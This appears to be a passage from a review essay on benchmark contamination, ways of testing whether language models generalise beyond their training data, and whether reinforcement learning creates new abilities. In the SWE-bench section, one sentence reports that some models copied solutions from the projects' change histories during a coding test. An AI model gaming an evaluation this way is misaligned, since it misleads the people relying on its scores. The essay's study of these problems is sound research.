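Missed copies are a more serious problem. A paraphrased question may not share 13 consecutive words with the original, and a translated one almost certainly won't. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 per cent of its pretraining data, using vectors to find similar texts and a language model to judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set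 of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. When the researchers reproduced the filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team had described, none removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, though the Olmo team has since corrected the error.

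A definition this broad makes it hard to separate contamination from ordinary practice. One duplicate of an MBPP problem is a function that flattens a nested list, which any programming course might include. Spiesberger and colleagues also found that duplicates can help with questions they don't duplicate. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including four rewordings of each item in one half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models fine-tuned without the rewordings, although part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the comparison model got worse. The rewordings had given the models practice for MuSR as well as answers to specific items.

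Developers can search for test items more thoroughly when the training set is small. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that combined exact matching, near-duplicate search and a comparison of meaning. It compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, or about 5 million pairs. OLMo 2's training data contains about 3 billion documents, so checking it against the same test items would involve trillions of pairs.

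Confirming that a test leaked into the training data doesn't show how much the leak raised a model's score. *The Contamination Paradox* attributes memorisation of a test to the model's capacity and to how much memorising the test would lower the training loss. More copies of the test raise scores, but earlier research found that leaked tests had little or no effect on the scores of models trained on very large amounts of data for their size, as many leading models are.

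### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model is given a real report of a problem in the code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding progress. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

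One reason was contamination. For every task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out anything they had memorised. GPT-5 was given the official repair, so in the strongest cases another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models being questioned reproduced official repairs or exact details of the task descriptions for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the description and the repair, including the line numbers.

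This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models had memorised, so the effect on their scores is hard to judge. GPT-5.2 did solve 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed knowledge of the parameter from the software's later history. OpenAI treats this as a sign of contamination, but it could equally be ordinary knowledge of a popular program, the kind an experienced programmer picks up from release notes.

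The other reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 16 per cent of the full set. Some hidden tests rejected correct repairs for using a different function name from the official repair. Such flaws make contamination matter more, because a model that has memorised the official repair can pass a test that a better programmer would fail.

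OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probe had found rarer and milder contamination. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Even a perfect search of those models' training data would not have revealed this copying, because they looked up the answers during the test.

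### Tracing an answer to its source

Unlike an overlap search, which starts from the test questions, a tracing tool starts from what the model wrote. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no such method in 2024. A year later, Liu and colleagues released OLMoTrace, which does part of this tracing for the Olmo models, whose training data is public.

OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. Starting at each point in a model's answer, it finds the longest run of text that also occurs word for word in the training data. It then discards any run that lies inside a longer one, keeps those with the least common combinations of words, and shows up to ten source documents for each. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

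In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an Olmo model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. OLMoTrace found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. The model's training therefore included at least that calculation. But the step is standard, and the model might have written it without training on that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output.

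Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks the matching text into short fragments that also appear in many unrelated documents.

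A tool like this could find "23 + 34 = 57" in the training data but could not show whether the model recalled that line or computed the answer. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an output, come closer to answering that question but require too much computation to run over trillions of tokens.

### What an outsider can establish

Most developers do not publish their training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* that most models have no public figures on how much of the test data was in the training data, and that third parties cannot measure this directly.

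Outsiders can sometimes tell that a model trained on a particular text. If a model without a search tool reproduces a long passage that it couldn't have guessed or taken from the prompt, it almost certainly trained on that passage. Benchmark designers make this easier to check by adding a canary string to their files, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to filter those files out of their training data. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the string from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. But the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation, so a model can reproduce it without having trained on any of the questions.

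A model's failure to recite a text is only weak evidence that the text wasn't in its training data, because another prompt might succeed and models learn from much text that they can't repeat word for word. If the model's weights are public, an outsider can instead fine-tune it and several others on the same task data, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. An unusually small gain suggests that the model had already trained on the task, though a model that was already good at it for other reasons would also gain little.

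When the training data is secret, outsiders can sometimes show that it included a task but can almost never show that it didn't. It is safest to assume that the model has seen many examples of tasks that are common on the web, such as short sums or translation between English and French.

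## Testing whether a model goes beyond its training examples

Outsiders can rarely rule out that a task was in the training data, so researchers who study generalisation look for questions whose answers could not have been copied from the data. These questions can be close to the training examples or far from them. For example, a model that has seen "23 + 34 = 57" might be tested on 23 + 35, then on a sum of two ten-digit numbers, then on a sum in base 9. It could easily manage the first and fail on the others. A test of generalisation is therefore informative only if we know roughly how far its questions were from the training examples.

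### Holding back combinations

The standard test in machine learning splits a set of examples in two, with one part for training and the other for testing. For addition, a researcher could train a model on most pairs of two-digit numbers and test it on the rest. Success would show that the model can solve sums it hasn't seen, but not that it can add longer numbers, because every held-out pair closely resembles pairs in the training set. A stricter test holds back a whole type of problem, such as all sums with more than three digits.

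This design requires control over the training data, so researchers often train their own models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) studied step-by-step reasoning in language models trained from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, so the researchers knew every example the models had seen. They tested the models on questions that differed from the training examples in task, length or format. The models' reasoning broke down as the questions became less like the training data, and the paper calls such reasoning a "brittle mirage". It argues that a model learns to produce reasoning that resembles the worked reasoning in its data, which helps only when the question also resembles the data.

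The main objection to this experiment is that its models were far smaller than the ones people use, and size seems to affect how far a model generalises. In the translation experiments by Briakou and colleagues, the larger model depended less on translated examples. The small models were also trained only on artificial puzzles, whereas commercial models are trained on text about thousands of related tasks. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write out plausible reasoning without learning to reason in general, but it doesn't show where a much larger model's reasoning would fail.

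Researchers can also hold back combinations when they fine-tune a large model, even if they know little about its pretraining. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) did this by replacing the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels like "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between these hidden cities and named ones, with about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. The named cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, because a close neighbour would have revealed its identity. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with memorised figures.

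No training example identified City 50337 as Paris, but the fine-tuned models still did consistently better than a baseline when asked which country the city was in or what people ate there. In most experiments, the baseline came from asking the same kind of question about the wrong names, which accounts for answers that a model tends to give regardless of the name. In another task, GPT-3.5 was trained on single input-output pairs from an unknown function, such as 19 and 6, and could sometimes write out the function, in this case "divide by 3 and round down".

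The models had to combine evidence from many documents, since no single distance identifies a city. They also did worse when they were given up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead, which suggests that they worked out the hidden facts during fine-tuning, not when answering. But the results were unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. Its distance estimates were off by only 283 kilometres on average for faraway cities, but they were less accurate for cities closer than any in its training data. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks both attempted. Treutlein and colleagues chose tasks that would demonstrate the effect, so their results don't show how often it happens in ordinary training. The models had also learned the geography of Paris in pretraining, so they only had to connect it to an unfamiliar name.

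### Comparing common tasks with rare ones

A model that has learned a general procedure should do equally well on two tasks that require it, even if one is common on the web and the other is rare. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this idea to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. They predicted that models trained to guess the next word would do better when the task, the input or the correct answer was common in text, even on tasks where this should make no difference.

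One of the tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the web as a shift of 12, because people have long used it to hide spoilers and punchlines. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The second answer is fluent English but has little to do with the coded text.

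Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of the correct 490.2. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on some of the larger comparisons.

| Task | What differed | Common or likely version | Rare or unlikely version |
|---|---|---|---|
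| Decoding a shift cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

The design can mislead if the two versions differ in difficulty. Shifting 13 places forwards gives the same result as shifting 13 places backwards, so a model that shifts in the wrong direction will still decode a shift of 13 correctly, but not a shift of 12. The comparisons between likely and unlikely answers avoid this problem because the procedure stays the same, so they are better evidence that GPT-4 leaned towards probable text.

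Even so, GPT-4 had not simply memorised its answers. Guessing would almost never decode an improbable string of words, but GPT-4 did so 13 per cent of the time. It seems to have had a decoding procedure that worked poorly and a strong tendency to write likely sentences, which made it more accurate when the answer was a likely sentence and less accurate otherwise.

A later paper, *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), suggests that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had memorised how English words look under one particular shift cipher. Across the several models tested on shift ciphers, accuracy generally fell from the first character of the answer to the third. But GPT-4o was equally accurate on all three characters when the text was ordinary English and the shift was 3, the one Julius Caesar is said to have used.

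These results describe older models. McCoy and colleagues also considered only the effects of next-word prediction and left later training for future work. Today's leading models get far more reinforcement learning and usually reason at length before they answer, so their accuracy may depend less on how common a task is.

### Altering familiar problems

Evaluators can change one detail of a well-known problem so that the memorised answer is wrong. If a model still gives the standard solution to a riddle after they remove the condition that made that solution necessary, it has probably recognised the riddle without working through the new version. Evaluators can also write several versions of a new problem and check whether a model solves them all.

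*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used the second approach to test 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The tasks include counting mugs in a photograph, reversing strings and following formatting instructions.

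Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated two kinds of score. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are correct. If c of n attempts were correct, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six has a pass@4 of 1, because any four of its attempts include a correct one. Its pass^4 is only 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the pass^4 scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance that the model gets all 16 attempts right.

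The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single attempt. On the stricter family score they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of this drop occurs because a single mistake in 16 attempts counts against the model. The researchers also chose the questions for difficulty, and at least one model had answered each question incorrectly while they were writing the test. Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues didn't ask them to solve the variants, so there is no human score for consistency.

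The pattern of failures is more informative than the scores. It shows that the top 12 models mostly had the abilities being tested but did not apply them every time. A model that lacked an ability should fail most of the questions in a family, but failing one question hardly predicted failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5 per cent, close to the 77.4 per cent expected if failures on the four questions were completely unrelated. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had only one failed question.

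Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. On that variant, 78 of 108 attempts were wrong, compared with 11 wrong attempts across the other three questions. The variant was evidently harder for models, even though the researchers had checked that its logic was the same. A model can therefore fail an altered problem because the alteration made it harder, not because the model had memorised the original.

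About 73 per cent of wrong answers were errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. In 8 per cent, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the detail that had changed, which suggests reliance on familiar text. McCoy and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4, and it persists in 2026.

Three models had family scores above 97 per cent on questions about mathematics and manipulating symbols. Some of these questions resemble tasks that GPT-4 had difficulty with in 2023, although Kelly and colleagues did not compare likely answers with unlikely ones. Much of the models' consistency came from reasoning before answering. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on these questions fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent. The same model can therefore get very different results on a test of generalisation,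 depending on how long it reasons.

### Finding the documents behind an answer

Another approach is to estimate which training documents made the model more likely to give a particular answer. The most influential documents should contain the answer if the model recalled it, or demonstrate a general method if the model used one to work the answer out.

The direct way to measure a document's importance is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. That would be far too expensive for millions of documents, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result. Suppose the parameters θ* give the lowest average loss L over N documents. Now give one document, x_j, a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become

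θ*(ε) = argmin over θ of [ (1/N) Σ L(x_i, θ) + ε L(x_j, θ) ]

Setting ε to −1/N would delete the document. For small values of ε, the parameters move at the rate

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x_j, θ*)

The gradient ∇L gives the direction of the parameter change that raises the document's loss fastest, so the minus sign means the parameters move to lower it. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. In effect, dividing by H lets the parameters move further in directions where the average loss is flat.

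The last step converts the change in the parameters into a change in the answer. If f is the log-probability that the model gives to its answer, the chain rule gives

influence of x_j on the answer = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x_j, θ*)

The score is large and positive when training on the document pushes the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

The estimate can be close for a very simple model. If the model's only parameter is the average of 100 numbers, and its loss on each number is half the squared distance between that number and the parameter, then H is 1. If the average is 10 and one number is 30, the formula predicts that deleting the 30 will lower the average by 20/100, or 0.2. The true change is 20/99, or about 0.202. The calculation is much harder for a language model, because its Hessian would have billions of rows and columns. Researchers approximate the Hessian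 by treating the network's layers as independent and leaving out some of the parameters.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the pretraining data for even one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining itself, so the study sampled 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, and scored each one against 80 questions per model. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and the other half required simple mathematical reasoning, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation.

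The answers to factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the questions put to the smaller model and 30 per cent of those put to the larger one. The answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. For these questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation, in formulas or code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem also tended to influence answers to slope problems with different numbers, whereas documents that mattered for one fact were mostly irrelevant to other facts.

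This suggests that the models had learned a method from many examples and then applied it to new numbers. The evidence is limited because the formula relies on approximations and estimates how the probability of an answer changes, not whether its correctness changes. Ruis and colleagues checked the formula by removing influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining the model, which lowered accuracy more than removing random documents did. They also chose kinds of problem that the models already got right at least 80 per cent of the time, so the results don't cover problems that the models found hard.

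Finding slopes therefore counts as both directly trained and generalised in these models. Ruis and colleagues found that methods carried over only within a type of problem, such as from finding one slope to finding another. They did not show that learning about slopes helped the models solve equations.

### Posing problems that nobody had solved

Unlike the other designs, testing a model on an unsolved problem makes it nearly certain that the answer was not in the training data, even if that data is secret. The main exception would be a published solution that nobody had noticed, which is unlikely for a famous problem that specialists have studied for decades. In 2026, AI models solved several such problems.

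The first was the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found a grid in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could have more than n^(1+o(1)) pairs, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

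The model was built for general reasoning and had not been trained specifically for mathematics. Its proof starts from Erdős's idea. He treated the points of a grid as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, and used facts about sums of two squares to find many pairs of points the same distance apart. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems from algebraic number theory. Each system forms a lattice in a space of many dimensions, and the proof projects part of this lattice onto a plane. As the number of dimensions grows, the number of unit distances grows fast enough to exceed Erdős's limit.

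*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checks and simplifies the proof and traces the origins of its ideas. Mathematicians already knew how to construct infinite sequences of suitable number systems and had used them to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. A key counting argument resembles one from earlier work on number fields. The new step was to let the number systems grow without limit and apply them to this problem. Bloom explains that people had missed it because someone would have had to try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist in generalising his construction, and know enough of a distant field to finish the argument.

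Experts disagree about how original this was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the mathematicians who examined the proof, said that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model hadn't credited. The number theorist Arul Shankar thinks the result shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". These views are compatible if combining known ideas in a new way counts as original.

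A second system came close to the same combination. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, running as many cooperating agents without internet access, produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. The system took 15 rounds of exploration, carrying partial results and failed attempts forward from round to round. This second result makes it less likely that OpenAI's model succeeded through a single lucky guess.

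AI may be especially well suited to finding counterexamples. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) points out that a disproof needs only one example, whereas a proof must cover every case. A model could in principle try many candidates until one worked. The paper also mentions a claimed disproof of another conjecture that reportedly failed because the AI used an object the conjecture excludes. An AI's answer to an open problem is therefore evidence only after someone has checked it.

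The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a clearer case of one that a blind search would not have found. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps that turn a list of n complex numbers into another list of n. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that Claude Fable had helped to find. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently verified it with a proof-checking program.

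Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the map is very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The model must therefore have narrowed the search somehow. Mathematicians had no counterexample before July, which suggests that the answer was new. Cook asked Claude about the discovery a couple of days later, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), and it replied that no counterexample had been found. This reply is weaker evidence that the answer was new, because a model can fail to recall something it trained on.

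An AI model has since produced an algorithm that finds the cheapest set of links connecting every point in a network. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) present it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. No single example could establish this result, because the proof has to show that the algorithm works on every network.

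These results refute the idea that language models can only repeat answers from their training data, but the methods the model used may have been in that data. For example, the literature on minimum spanning trees already included a randomised linear-time algorithm and a linear-time way to check a finished tree. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which addresses a related problem, cites both. Rogers and Luccioni's challenge, to show an ability with no basis in the training data, therefore remains unmet. A published proof also doesn't show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, so it is better evidence of what a model can solve than of how reliably it does so.

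### How to measure the distance

Each of these tests measures distance from the training data differently. McCoy and colleagues used how often a task or answer appears in text, DataAlchemy used differences in task, length and format, and Ruis and colleagues looked at whether the influential documents contained the answer or only the method. There is no common scale for comparing decoding an unusual cipher with proving a theorem.

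Even with addition, it is hard to tell whether a model goes beyond its training examples. A new sum of two three-digit numbers is close to those examples by almost any measure, because the web is full of sums that need the same steps. GPT-3 did worse on longer numbers, but these need more steps and also appear less often in text, so either the length or the rarity could have caused the drop. To separate the two, researchers would need long sums that are common and short sums that are rare, or a model whose training data they control.

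For mathematical proofs, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests a measure in his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues. He proposes to count how much help an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. The help takes the form of hints, written as a string of k binary digits in a code that keeps common hints short. Because an expert could always try every possible string, he takes the difficulty to be something like

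2^k + t

where t is the time the expert needs to complete the proof with the hints. Hints that go against expectations should count for more. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one binary digit to write down, but if an expert gave the conjecture a 1 in 16 chance of being false, the hint would carry log₂ 16, or 4, digits' worth of information.

Gowers estimates that an expert would need only a few hints to find the unit distance proof. After deciding to look for a counterexample, the expert would naturally try to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested that the next useful hint would be to use a sequence of ever larger number systems while keeping certain quantities within them bounded. Gowers thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would have needed many more hints, because it used several surprising ideas. He calls these estimates speculation, and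 expected AI to soon solve problems that would be harder to dismiss as easy in hindsight.

His measure starts from what a human expert knows, but a model starts from its training data. An expert in geometry might need a long hint to think of using algebraic number theory, while a model trained on the literature of both fields might need a much shorter one. A proof that is far from what any one mathematician knows can therefore be fairly close to the model's training data.

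## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or strengthens existing ones

Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to say how far an ability is from the training data, because the model trains on its own attempts. A developer who rewards correct ten-digit sums trains a base model directly to add, but the reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the model starts from the right, carries a one or checks the result. If the trained model does these things, it may have discovered them during reinforcement learning, or it may have learned them from web pages in pretraining and now use them more often.

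The debate mostly concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, in which a program checks each answer. The reward r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward

J = E[r]

averaged over the training problems and the model's attempts at them. Training cannot reward a method that never appears in an attempt, which is a reason to think that it only strengthens what the base model can already do. On the other hand, each round starts from the model that the last round produced, so many small changes could add up to a method that the base model would practically never have used.

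### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out whether a base model already had an ability, researchers let it try each problem many times and calculate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail 256 times in a row with probability 0.99^256, or about 0.08. It therefore has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. Evaluators don't know p, so they usually generate n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate

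pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where the fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one.

A model can improve on pass@1 while getting worse on pass@k at large k. On a two-problem test, for example, this can happen if reinforcement learning makes the model much better at the first problem but stops it from ever solving the second.

| Model | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
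|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants a single answer, but the base model has the higher average with 11 or more attempts per problem.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossing on all their benchmarks. For mathematics, they mainly compared LLaMA-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on school and competition problems. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to the AIME competition. The trained models were ahead on a single attempt, but the base models passed them between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the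 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

The pattern also held for programming, for mathematics problems with pictures, and for two models known for strong AIME results, although reinforcement learning initially put those two nearly 30 per cent ahead of their base models. When Yue and colleagues ran the training themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms and found little difference between them. Each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

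Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so a low value means the model assigns the text a high probability. For the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more likely of the base model's own solutions. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, doesn't take a model beyond the limits of its base model. But the perplexity comparison used only two AIME problems, so this conclusion rests mainly on the pass@k curves.

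Distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. This makes sense because the stronger model's solutions can contain methods that the weaker model would never produce, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own attempts.

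Evidence from inside models also suggests that reinforcement learning makes limited changes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improves behaviour by changing which outputs are likely, without altering how the model represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. But a model may not need a new representation of errors to learn a better order for its steps, so this finding doesn't rule out the model learning new methods.

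### Problems gained and problems lost

A fall in total pass@256 can hide some gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues by following individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. As training continued, it stopped solving a growing number of other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The paper attributes the losses to overtraining and argues that they would lower the total whether or not the model had learned anything new.

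It supports this with an experiment that limited training updates to problems the model solved a given number of times in eight attempts. Updates from problems it never solved in those attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks. Updates from problems it solved more often could lower pass@256, and the declines tended to grow with the success rate. The choice of training problems therefore seems to explain part of what Yue and colleagues found.

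The base model could probably already solve some of the "gained" problems, but very rarely. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 97 per cent of the time. A "lost" problem may also still be solvable after training. If training lowers the success rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, pass@256 falls from 92 to 23 per cent.

The losses occur because reinforcement learning has little to reward when the model rarely tries the right action, as *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) demonstrates with a game. The familiar action is to use a key, which usually works, but sometimes the model should switch to a hammer. Reinforcement learning generally improved the model's decisions, closing 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible player. When the model very rarely tried the hammer, however, training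 had almost no successful switches to reward and kept rewarding the key. This reduced the base model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

Reinforcement learning can make a model lose an unusual mathematical method that solves a few hard problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model could solve and the trained model can't, since a higher pass@1 doesn't reveal them. It also proposes a training method that can preserve correct answers the base model produces only occasionally. To add new ones, the paper says, developers still need something else, such as distillation, search or a sequence of gradually harder problems.

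### When success at large k is luck

If the answers are easy to guess, a high pass@k is weak evidence of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 23 per cent chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts and a 64 per cent chance in 1,024. On a yes-or-no question, it has a 75 per cent chance in two attempts.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with success rates below 5 per cent. On GSM8K, the base and trained models had each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the base model had valid reasoning for 5 of the 6 problems that the researchers could judge, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The AIME samples are too small to show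 how much guessing there was, but they show that guessing doesn't account for all the correct answers. Programming problems provide better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

A base model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time must have learned a great deal about it, because that rate is far above chance when the solution is long. Yue and colleagues concede that even a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. But if it had 100,000 tokens to choose from, its chance of writing one particular 100-token solution would be 1 in 10^500. There are many ways to word a solution, but nowhere near enough to raise that chance to 1 in 100.

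Harding and Sharadin's definition of an ability requires a model to succeed reliably when it tries, so a model that fails 99 times in 100 doesn't qualify. By this standard, reinforcement learning that raises the success rate to 90 per cent gives the model a new ability. But if the test conditions include 256 attempts and a program that picks out a correct one, the base model and the program form a system that succeeds 92 per cent of the time. This works for code with good tests or for proofs that a computer can check, but it doesn't help someone who asks for a medical diagnosis and can't tell which of 256 different answers is right.

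Pass@k at large k therefore measures what a model could do with a reliable checker, or with more training of the right kind. Yue and colleagues call it the limit of the model's ability. This makes reinforcement learning look less useful than it is, because most of what users want is for rare successes to become reliable.

### Learning to combine known skills

Mathematics benchmarks are a poor place to look for new abilities, because the base models had probably seen many similar problems in pretraining. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a task that could not have appeared on any web page. They defined a set of functions that change strings of letters, and counted predicting the output of one function as a skill. For example, if f reversed a string and g doubled its last letter, the model would have to work out that f("abc") is "cba" and g(f("abc"))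 is "cbaa".

The model first learned the single functions through ordinary next-token training. Yuan and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning on either single functions or pairs. The datasets they released for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* contain 118,000 examples for the first stage, 500,000 for each kind of reinforcement learning and about 2,050 problems for the hardest test (level 8).

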